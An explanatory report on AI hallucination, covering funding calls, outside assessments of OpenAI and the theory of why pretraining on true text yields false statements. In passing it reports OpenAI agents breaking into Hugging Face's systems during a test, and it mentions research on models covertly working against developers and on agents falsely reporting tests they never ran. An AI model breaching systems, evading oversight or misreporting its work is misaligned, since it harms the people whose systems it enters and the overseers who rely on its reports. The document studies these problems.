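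As a compromise, the company publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 appeared, the net scores of 86 models on the two parts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This was expected because no model had yet had a chance to train on the public questions. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on them. Outsiders can also check the wording and reference answers of the public questions, but they have to take the quality of the private ones on trust.

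## What have developers and funders asked outside researchers to do?

Companies, government agencies and a philanthropic funder have issued research calls on hallucination or closely related problems. A research call is a public invitation to work on a stated problem, with money, data, model access or a competition attached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not seem to have issued a grant call devoted to hallucination alone. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found none. This is weak evidence, particularly for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were not checked separately in the December search. OpenAI and Anthropic have funded outside work on mental health and mathematics, and OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its internal models.

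### Calls that name hallucination

The broadest request is *Enhancing Factuality and Reasoning in Generative AI Models*, from the networking company Cisco. It is numbered RFP-24-05, so it probably dates from 2024. Cisco asked for tools that detect hallucinations and for tests of how well they work on different kinds of model. It also listed eight ways to improve accuracy and reasoning, including formal methods, groups of models that solve problems together, better prompts and better selection of training examples. The list covers most of what the field was trying at the time, and Cisco also invited other ideas. It did not state a funding amount or offer access to models. Universities keep the rights to what they invent, and Cisco expects them to publish.

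Microsoft gave academics access to leading models through a grant programme called Accelerating Foundation Models Research. Microsoft Research's *AFMR* (2024) lists hallucinations and unfaithful output among the problems that one group of projects addressed. In the most relevant project, Seung-won Hwang of Seoul National University proposed teaching models to consult search engines and other outside tools while they answer, and to learn directly from those tools instead of from costly human feedback. Other projects in the group concerned radar data and the way children learn language, so it is unclear how much of the programme dealt with hallucination.

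The US government's main effort is *BENGAL*, a two-year programme run by IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the intelligence services. The programme began in 2026 and covers hallucination, the leakage of sensitive information, and the handling of biased or deliberately corrupted sources. IARPA wants techniques that detect and reduce false output with as little damage as possible to a model's ability to draw inferences.

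That condition makes the task harder. If one report places a ship in port on Monday and another places it 300 miles away on Tuesday, an analyst would want the model to conclude that the ship sailed, although neither report mentions a departure. A filter that removed everything the documents do not state would remove this conclusion along with any invented claims. A research team therefore has to separate faithfulness errors from sound inferences, even though both go beyond the text.

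IARPA's lead contractors are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. They have to deliver working prototype software, which Los Alamos National Laboratory tests. Independent testing is an advantage because most teams in the field choose the questions on which they report results. The programme's weakness is its slow pace. IARPA published the call in November 2023 and closed it in February 2024, about two years before the work began. The applicants wrote their proposals before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and the systems they now study behave differently from those they had planned for.

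Kathleen McKeown of Columbia leads one of the projects, CEDAR, with Dilek Hakkani-Tur and Heng Ji of the University of Illinois. Adams (2026) reports in *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* that the team wants to train models to recognise when they lack knowledge and to reply "I don't know". The team is also studying how to update a model's knowledge, manage its memory, and make it simulate possible outcomes before it acts.

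Part of the work uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The researchers look at how the consistency of the model's answers changes with temperature, and use the pattern of change to separate stable knowledge from lucky guesses, misinformation and ignorance. Hakkani-Tur claims that this works better than standard methods based on entropy, a measure of how widely the answers vary, but Adams gives no figures. Hakkani-Tur also says that no current method detects when a model is confidently wrong at every temperature, because its answers are as consistent as they would be if it knew the fact.

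CEDAR also has an early finding about faithfulness errors in conversation. Models are more likely to agree with an earlier statement if the transcript attributes it to a human. The team is therefore testing whether it helps to attribute earlier turns to software agents, or to reduce a conversation to a list of the facts stated in it. If the finding holds up, it would help anyone who asks a model to summarise a meeting, because the remedy changes only the input and requires no retraining.

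The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $600,000 to Yulia Tsvetkov at the University of Washington for *Building Knowledgeable, Reliable, and Proactive Language Models for Accurate Health Information*, a project running from September 2026 to August 2029. It uses women's health as its test case because the subject covers conditions as different as breast cancer, osteoporosis and autoimmune disease. The researchers plan to build a collection of medical evidence in English, Spanish and French, with a reliability score for each item, and benchmarks that change as the evidence does. They will then train models to cite their evidence precisely, state calibrated confidence, abstain when confidence is low, and ask a question when a request is ambiguous or incomplete.

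Clarifying questions get less attention than the other remedies, though they suit medicine well. A woman who asks whether a drug is safe may not mention that she is pregnant, and even a model with complete information about the drug could then give her a false answer. Avoiding that error depends on identifying what her question leaves out, rather than on more knowledge or better calibration about drugs.

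### A call about what models know to be false

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered larger grants in 2026, from $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. It sought research in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and wanted ways to detect deceptive behaviour and steer models towards truthfulness. Applicants could ask for computing resources instead of the money to buy them. Applications closed on 26 May 2026, with decisions due that summer. The organisation described the programme as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment.

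The call covers only part of the hallucination problem. Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. A chatbot that has not learned what PGGB stands for and invents a meaning does not fit this definition, because its answer contradicts no correct belief. Ren and colleagues drew the same distinction between mistakes and lies in their benchmark. But the call's detailed list of behaviours is wider, and includes claims made with misleading confidence, fabrications about the conversation so far, and false claims about the model's own abilities. A confident guess about PGGB could qualify if the model's internal state showed that it was guessing, and so could an agent's report of a test it never ran.

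Schmidt Sciences also required the new tools to outperform methods that do not use a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This is a good requirement because examining weights is expensive and often impossible for outsiders. If asking a model the same question several times works equally well, most users would not need the more elaborate tool. The organisation said it would also welcome negative results, in which ordinary training methods consistently beat those based on interpretability.

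The table sets out the terms of these calls and awards.

| Funder | Dates | Work related to hallucination | Money | Models or computing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | From January 2024 | One theme among several in work on improving models | Grants | Access to leading models | A list of papers by funded teams, on many subjects |
| Cisco | Probably 2024 | Detection, factual accuracy and reasoning | No sum named | None offered | None listed |
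| IARPA | Call in November 2023, two years of work from 2026 | Detection and reduction without loss of inference | No budget given | None specified | Early claims from CEDAR, without figures |
| Schmidt Sciences | Applications due May 2026 | Detecting deception and steering models towards truthfulness | $300,000 to $1 million a project | Computing on request | Decisions due in summer 2026 |
| NSF | September 2026 to August 2029 | Fewer false statements, calibrated confidence, abstention and clarifying questions in health | $600,000 | None specified | Work has only begun |

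Very little of this has produced results that anyone could put into a product, partly because the three public and philanthropic efforts all began in 2026. The older company programmes were broad, and particular improvements in a chatbot are hard to trace back to them.

### Competitions and released code

In a competition or shared task, the organiser supplies the questions and the scoring method, and anyone can enter. For the 2024 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, Meta built a competition around CRAG, a set of factual questions with web material to search. Wrong answers lost points but abstentions did not, so a team could score higher by having its system decline to answer some questions. Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval workshop in 2025, asked entrants to mark the hallucinated words in model output in 14 languages. Google's FACTS leaderboard began with a test of whether long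 answers stay within a supplied document. These mostly test faithfulness, and they complement question sets such as AA-Omniscience, which test what models remember.

OpenAI has released code that lets outsiders repeat its work on hallucination, though it has not attached a prize to that work. *Reproducing the experiments* gives instructions for the main tests in the 2026 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. The program downloads SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, sends them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and uses GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. The researchers scored each model with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, both with an open rubric and with the question alone. They also tried a simple remedy in which the program asks for two answers and replaces them with "I don't know" if they are inconsistent.

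The experiment cost $2,778.56. Grok 4 cost the most to run, at $949.52, and Claude Opus 4.5 the least, at $154.40. The procedure implies about ten answers per question from each model, or roughly 170,000 in all, at less than two cents each including grading. Tsvetkov's NSF award would pay for more than 200 such experiments. The price of querying leading models therefore does not prevent university researchers from studying hallucination in them.

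In the paper, OpenAI also makes an unfunded request to the whole field. It wants the people who run mainstream tests to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI study links AI hallucinations to flawed testing incentives*.

### What the large laboratories fund instead

The closest thing to a hallucination grant from a leading laboratory is for work in mathematics. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, which supports basic science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians evaluate research that AI systems produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported that the total includes both money and resources. OpenAI's share is $5 million, and none of the three partners said how the rest is split. The foundation will choose recipients from proposals, and the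 two companies will supply AI tools and computing.

The announcement followed OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had undermined an argument and a construction and affected two dependent papers. Some of the remaining 719 have no version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, and OpenAI warns that these may contain errors. A false proof that looks sound is a plausible falsehood, so it counts as a hallucination under the broad definition. But the money will help people judge the output and develop standards for reviewing it, and the companies are still responsible for making their models produce fewer false proofs.

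Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. Once a statement and its proof are in Lean, a computer can check every step. No such check exists for a biography or a summary of a patient's records, so methods that succeed with proofs may not work for these tasks.

Both companies have funded work on mental health. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* offered up to $2 million in total and had attracted more than 1,000 applications by January 2026. According to *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026), Anthropic will award $5 million for benchmarks that test whether a model answers a distressed user safely. A model could presumably fail such a benchmark by giving false medical information, but also by giving dangerous advice with its facts right. Anthropic's programme is still a useful precedent because it pays outsiders to write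 tests. It could fund factuality tests on the same terms, which would address Norman and colleagues' complaint that experts come in too late.

OpenAI also supports research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* put the fund's total at more than £27 million, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI does not choose the projects. In April OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of agents (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reported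 that fellows receive stipends, model access and technical support. A project on hallucination could fit under robustness or evaluation, but it would have to compete with projects on other safety problems.

OpenAI has committed up to $14.5 million in total to mathematics, mental health and alignment. Its own staff study hallucination and published the papers discussed above, so these commitments do not show that it neglects the subject. It more likely treats factual accuracy as part of improving its product, which companies tend to do themselves. They tend to seek outside help where they need independent judgement or want to reassure the public.

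### The embedded assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI went beyond grants and agreed to bring outside assessors into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations. OpenAI was under pressure after its agents, during a test in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It had also committed to independent assessments in an agreement with the White House.

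The assessors will study alignment and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of this work is about factual error, although some findings may be relevant to it. For example, Transluce will review tests of deception, which could reveal when a model makes a claim that it internally represents as false.

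According to the OpenAI blog post that ITPro quotes, assessors receive some of the same resources as the company's own researchers, depending on the evaluation. These include model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Although the assessments cover other subjects, a team studying hallucination would want nearly the same resources. With checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, it could find out when a model begins to answer questions it used to decline.

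In practice the terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December 2026, with a few models and some internal tests. Transluce's staff will be able to read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve each team member and any request for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

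The assessors have some protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce controls the text of its report and will give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also disclose which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will know roughly what evidence is missing.

Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, on the narrow scope of the work. She said that only two of the four teams seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects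 to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a company should not have the final say over an investigation of itself. This objection is strong when the question is whether a company can be trusted, but it matters less for a study of why models get dates wrong, because the company has less reason to hide the answer. For hallucination research, how long outside researchers have access and whether they can publish would matter more than who approves the staff.

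### What outsiders can and cannot study

Anyone with a paid account can ask a commercial model questions and read its answers, which is enough to measure error rates, compare ways of wording a question, check whether answers agree with one another, and test how much supplying documents helps. Zhao and colleagues needed even less to study invented references, because they worked entirely from published papers and databases. Outside researchers have produced much of the best evidence on how large the problem is, and better access to the models would not have improved most of it.

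The cause of a particular error is much harder to study from outside. Three chatbots failed to identify PGGB, the Production Guild of Great Britain. The name may have been missing from their training text, or it may have appeared only once or twice, too rarely to be learned. Or the models may have learned the name but failed to produce it when asked. A search tool would help in the first two cases, while rewording the question might be enough in the third. A researcher cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is right, and cannot check without the training data.

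Developers disclose little about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires this data. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI named only broad categories, such as public internet text, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Researchers cannot tell from these categories whether a fact appeared in training, or how many times.

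Without the weights, researchers also cannot look inside a model for signs that it is guessing, or retrain it and see what changes. They can do both with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A method that fails to detect guesses in any open model is unlikely to work in a closed one. A method that succeeds in open models still may not work in the leading commercial models, because these differ in size and post-training, and post-training strongly affects whether a model abstains.

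Access to a model's internal state could help with the case CEDAR leaves unsolved, in which a model gives the same false answer every time. Comparing the answers cannot reveal the error, but a method that reads the internal state might find a difference between this answer and a well-founded one. There may be no such difference, however, because a model that learned a popular myth from thousands of web pages could represent it in the same way as a fact. The projects that Schmidt Sciences funds should provide evidence on this, at least for open models.

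Usage logs, the records of what people ask and what the model replies, are the hardest thing for outside researchers to replace. No public test can establish how often ordinary users receive false answers, because only the developer knows what they ask. OpenAI can choose prompts that resemble real conversations, but outsiders have to trust that the resemblance is close. Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* makes the same complaint about mental health research. It compares OpenAI's grants in that field, which range from $5,000 to $100,000, with the 2024 median of $642,918 for a US National Institute of Mental Health project grant, and argues that usage records would contribute more than the money.

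People tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and families, so privacy is a serious reason for caution about giving researchers access. A developer could still let researchers run a fixed analysis inside its own systems and take away only the totals, such as the share of medical answers that contained a false claim. Academic researchers already work with tax and health records under comparable restrictions.

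Outsiders who are given access also have limited time. Mother Jones reported that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Investigators who have to hurry will rely more on language models, and will then have to check the output for the same kind of error that hallucination researchers are trying to reduce.

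### The case for coordination, and the case against

Some changes are useful if every company makes them but unattractive for one company to make alone. For example, most tests give no credit for abstaining, so a developer whose model declines to answer whenever it is unsure falls behind competitors whose models still guess. If the main tests all changed their scoring together, no developer would drop in the rankings for being the first to make this change.

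The same is true of definitions and tests. Each company can choose the questions and the denominator that suit it, so the results cannot be compared. The teams funded by IARPA, the NSF and Schmidt Sciences all work in some way on models that assess or report their own knowledge inaccurately, but the published terms don't require them to use a common set of questions. With a shared private test, run by a body that sells no models, funders could tell which of their methods works best. Los Alamos has that role within BENGAL, and extending it to other funders' projects would cost far less than the research itself.

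Outside researchers can also pursue ideas that a company would drop. When OpenAI announced its gift to The Alignment Project, it said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", Business Today reported. The remark was about alignment, but it also applies to research on hallucinations. For example, making a chatbot ask more questions before it answers might reduce errors but annoy customers, and a university can study that method without worrying about sales.

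However, developers hold most of what is needed to change a model: the weights, the data, the logs and the computing power. OpenAI said in the same announcement that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models. Developers have also made large improvements by themselves. Google, for example, nearly halved Gemini's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience within a few months, while BENGAL took about two years to get from the proposal deadline to the start of work.

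Coordination can also do harm. If every funder adopted one benchmark, researchers would concentrate on the errors it measures and neglect others, such as false reports by agents, which few tests cover. A common test would also force a choice between definitions that researchers still dispute. And a company that has found an effective training method has a commercial reason to keep it secret, which a research call is unlikely to change.

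These objections apply mostly to the search for better training methods, where competition between companies already works fairly well. They apply less to shared scoring and independent testing, which competition tends to undermine. A research call aimed at hallucination would therefore add most if it offered things that only developers have, such as counts of how often particular facts occur in the training data, checkpoints from before and after post-training, and totals from usage logs. A developer could provide all three without releasing its weights. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors already allow some supervised access to checkpoints and training data, so a similar arrangement for hallucination research looks feasible, provided that researchers have enough time and may publish their findings.

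## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

Counts of how often particular facts occur in the training data would be especially useful because the best-developed theory of hallucination depends on them. Kalai and colleagues proposed the theory in a September 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that a model that learns to predict text well during pretraining will make false statements even if all its training text was true, and that it will make many more about some kinds of fact than about others.

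The claim that training on true text leads to false statements needs a proof because some models never produce a falsehood. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, nor does one that only recites passages from an error-free training set. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of true text would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of data. The theory covers the models between these extremes, which learn from a large but limited sample of text and must also assign probabilities to sentences outside it.

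### Judging a statement and producing one

The argument starts with judging whether a given statement is valid, which is easier than writing one. Let V be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know," and let E be the set of plausible errors. Their sizes are |V| and |E|. Half of the test items are valid statements, sampled according to how often they appear in real text. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be picked. A classifier has to label each item valid or invalid, and guessing at random gets half of them wrong on average.

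Any language model can do this job, because it gives every possible statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. The cutoff is the probability that each error would have if the model produced nothing but errors, all equally often. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper connects the mistakes of this classifier with the false statements that the model itself generates:

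error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration at the cutoff 1/|E|. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above that cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

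The proof has separate cases for errors that the classifier accepts and valid statements that it rejects. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes each error with a probability of 1/(2|E|). Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

If the classifier rejects valid statements that together make up 10% of real text, its misclassification rate rises by five points, since valid statements are half of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 10% of its own probability to statements below the cutoff. Little of that can go to valid ones, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least 10% minus |V|/|E| minus δ, must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

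### A birthday the model has never seen

Suppose that a model has to state the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in its training data. Leaving aside 29 February, one date is true and 364 are false. The model has no reason to prefer any of them, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. The cutoff is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The theorem gives

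error rate ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364, or 99.725%

The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%, so the bound is almost exact here. If the model had put all its probability on the true date, the classifier would make no mistakes and the bound would be below zero. The theorem would then correctly allow an error rate of zero.

*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks the theorem against a model that always says "I don't know". Suppose that real text gives the birthday 90% of the time and admits ignorance the other 10%. The classifier accepts "I don't know" and rejects the true date, so its misclassification rate is 45%. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%, compared with 10% in real text, so δ is 90 points. Twice the misclassification rate minus δ is zero, so the theorem again allows an error-free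 model, though this one avoids errors only by predicting text very poorly.

Pretraining pushes models away from that solution. It minimises a loss that grows as the model gives lower probabilities to real text. Suppose all the probabilities above the cutoff are scaled up or down together, and the others adjust so that the total stays at 100%. Kalai and colleagues show that, at the start of this scaling, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of exactly δ. If δ is not zero, scaling in one direction or the other lowers the loss, so training has not finished.

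This is a weak kind of calibration because it concerns a single cutoff. Even a model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero. It is therefore reasonable to expect this calibration from pretraining, but there is little direct evidence from large models. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but this was measured on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that calibration over freely generated statements is a different property. A developer could estimate δ by sampling real and generated text and comparing how much of each is above the cutoff.

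### Facts that appear only once

To turn the birthday example into an overall error rate, we need to know how often questions are about people who never appear in the training data. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this from the data, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. A hundred celebrities account for 800 of them, at eight mentions each. The other 200 are of people who appear only once, perhaps in their obituaries. Because these make up 20% of the mentions, the Good-Turing estimate is that the next mention has a 20% chance of being about somebody new. To see why, consider what happens if you remove one mention at random. There is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 contain nothing about that person. The method works whatever the distribution of facts, and the typical error shrinks with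 the square root of the number of mentions.

Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. They mean that if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as they appear in the training data, about 20% of the questions will concern someone the model has never encountered. A calibrated model will mostly answer anyway, because it imitates texts whose writers knew the date, and almost all of those answers will be wrong.

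The 20% is a share of mentions rather than of people (two-thirds of the people in the example appear only once). The predicted errors are about people who never appear in the training data, and the people who appear once only help to estimate how common those missing people are. A model could perfectly recall every birthday in its training data and still have this error rate.

The full result, Theorem 3 in the *Nature* paper, allows for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

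error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, N is the number of examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies). For 1,000 examples the chance term is larger than 1, so the bound gives no information. For 100 million birthday examples, with s at 20% and δ at zero, the subtractions are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18%. The researchers also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random when it has not seen the answer. Its error rate would be at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is at most about two points below the true minimum.

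A model could avoid these errors by never naming a date it had not seen. But it would then give zero probability to the 20% of mentions that are new, so its δ would be about 20 points and its pretraining loss on those mentions would be infinite.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem, since the theorem already allows for them. In the setting the researchers analyse, each question has a fixed chance of being answered in real text rather than met with "I don't know". A calibrated model learns that chance, which depends on what the writers knew. To avoid false statements, it would need to abstain on the questions whose answers it had itself failed to learn.

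### The earlier theorem

Kalai and Vempala had proved a related result in 2023, for models that generate statements without a question and have no option to abstain. In its simplest form, it holds with a probability of 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements/false statements) − 7/√n

The letter n stands for the number of training documents. The main example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Nobody can work out from other posts whether this is true, and there are vastly more false combinations of person, food, day, place and reason than true ones. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates.

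The later theorem is much stronger for facts with fewer possible answers. A birthday has 364 false versions for each true one, so the third term in the 2023 bound is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points. The bound is therefore uninformative when the share of facts seen once is 20%. The comparable term in the later theorem is about half a percentage point.

The 2023 bound also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the second assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The paper also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the conclusion that it does so at about the rate of missing facts.

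### Spelling, letter counts and references

The theory predicts that error rates differ greatly between kinds of fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which builds on the 2023 theorem, summarises the theorem's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn by observing them, and systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules. Spelling is largely systematic, so a model that has read enough text can tell that "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is wrong without having seen that sentence before. Birthdays are arbitrary, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's. Country capitals are arbitrary too, but they appear so often in training data that almost none are seen only once, and models rarely get them wrong.

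Some errors come from the model itself rather than from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues call these poor-model errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, though the answer follows from the spelling. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, also make such errors because they predict each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, but a model that can use earlier words would solve the problem.

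Invented references are harder to explain. Authors want people to find their work, so a typical paper appears on web pages, in indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. Few references should therefore occur only once in the training text, and neither theorem requires a model to invent many of them. Models still do, as the growing number of fake references in scientific papers shows. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. That is plausible, but it means that the part of the theory that predicts a rate doesn't cover one of the best-documented kinds of hallucination.

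### An experiment with controlled training data

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2023 theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

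The theorem does not require a rate near 100% at the top of that range, because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The result is therefore compatible with the bound. Miao and Kearns also found that the strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data. They use the theorem to predict whether hallucination will rise or fall, not to calculate a rate.

They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on invented biographies. Training sets with fewer facts that appeared only once again led to fewer hallucinations. In a further experiment, they deliberately miscalibrated a small model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, though it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training. This fits the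 theory that a model can hallucinate less by being less well calibrated.

Repeating training examples is harder to recommend as a remedy. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. All the models were tiny by current standards. Repetition might also make a model bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. The paper's two listed reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", appear to be Kalai and Vempala themselves, so a replication by researchers unconnected to the theory would be valuable.

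### What the theorems assume and leave out

Theorem 1 holds for any model and assumes only error-free text and a clear division between valid statements and errors. Theorem 3 assumes much more, namely that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed list, and that the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. Real facts are rarely so independent of each other. Kalai and Vempala observe that someone who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, and that a model that learns such habits may hallucinate less.

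Theorem 3 also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and write that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold, but the rates could also be lower. If users mostly ask about celebrities while the training text is full of obituaries of little-known people, a model will get fewer of their questions wrong than the theorem predicts. It would get more wrong on a benchmark of obscure facts, such as AA-Omniscience.

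The theorems don't account for falsehoods in the training text, which models can learn and repeat. They also leave out changes in the world after training and questions unlike anything in the training data. The 2025 preprint gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because the question may be rare in training data. Some answers are too hard to compute, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message. The researchers expect most of these factors to add errors, so real pretrained models should make more errors than the theorems' minimum.

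The theory's largest omission is post-training. A finished chatbot may be badly calibrated, and it can abstain, so neither theorem sets a minimum for its error rate or shows that hallucination is inevitable. The rates of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 22% for Claude Fable 5.1, therefore cannot confirm or refute the theory. Kalai and colleagues separately attribute the many errors that remain after post-training to the way tests score guesses.

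The predicted rate is also hard to check before post-training. An outsider would need a pretrained model and a count of how often each fact appears in its training data, and the leading companies publish neither. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which changes how many facts appear once. So far, support for the predicted rate comes from small models and from broad patterns such as the contrast between birthdays and capitals.

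### Errors about facts the model can recall

Missing facts cannot explain every false answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give wrong answers even when they have the information they need. For pairs of similar scientists on Wikipedia, they used Gemini to write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. The model being tested had to choose between the two names without web access. Separately, they asked it about the decisive fact for each scientist. If it answered both questions correctly, they concluded that it had the knowledge it needed. They repeated the main test with both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

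The table shows the results for 2,925 questions.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Wrong when both facts were known | Wrong when at least one was not | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
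| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the model's errors came in cases where it had answered both factual questions correctly. But the last column makes missing knowledge look less important than it is. Gemini answered both questions correctly about 97% of the time, so most of its errors were bound to come from that group. Its error rate was about ten times as high when it missed at least one. In every setting, models did worse when they lacked a fact, but knowing both facts did not prevent all errors.

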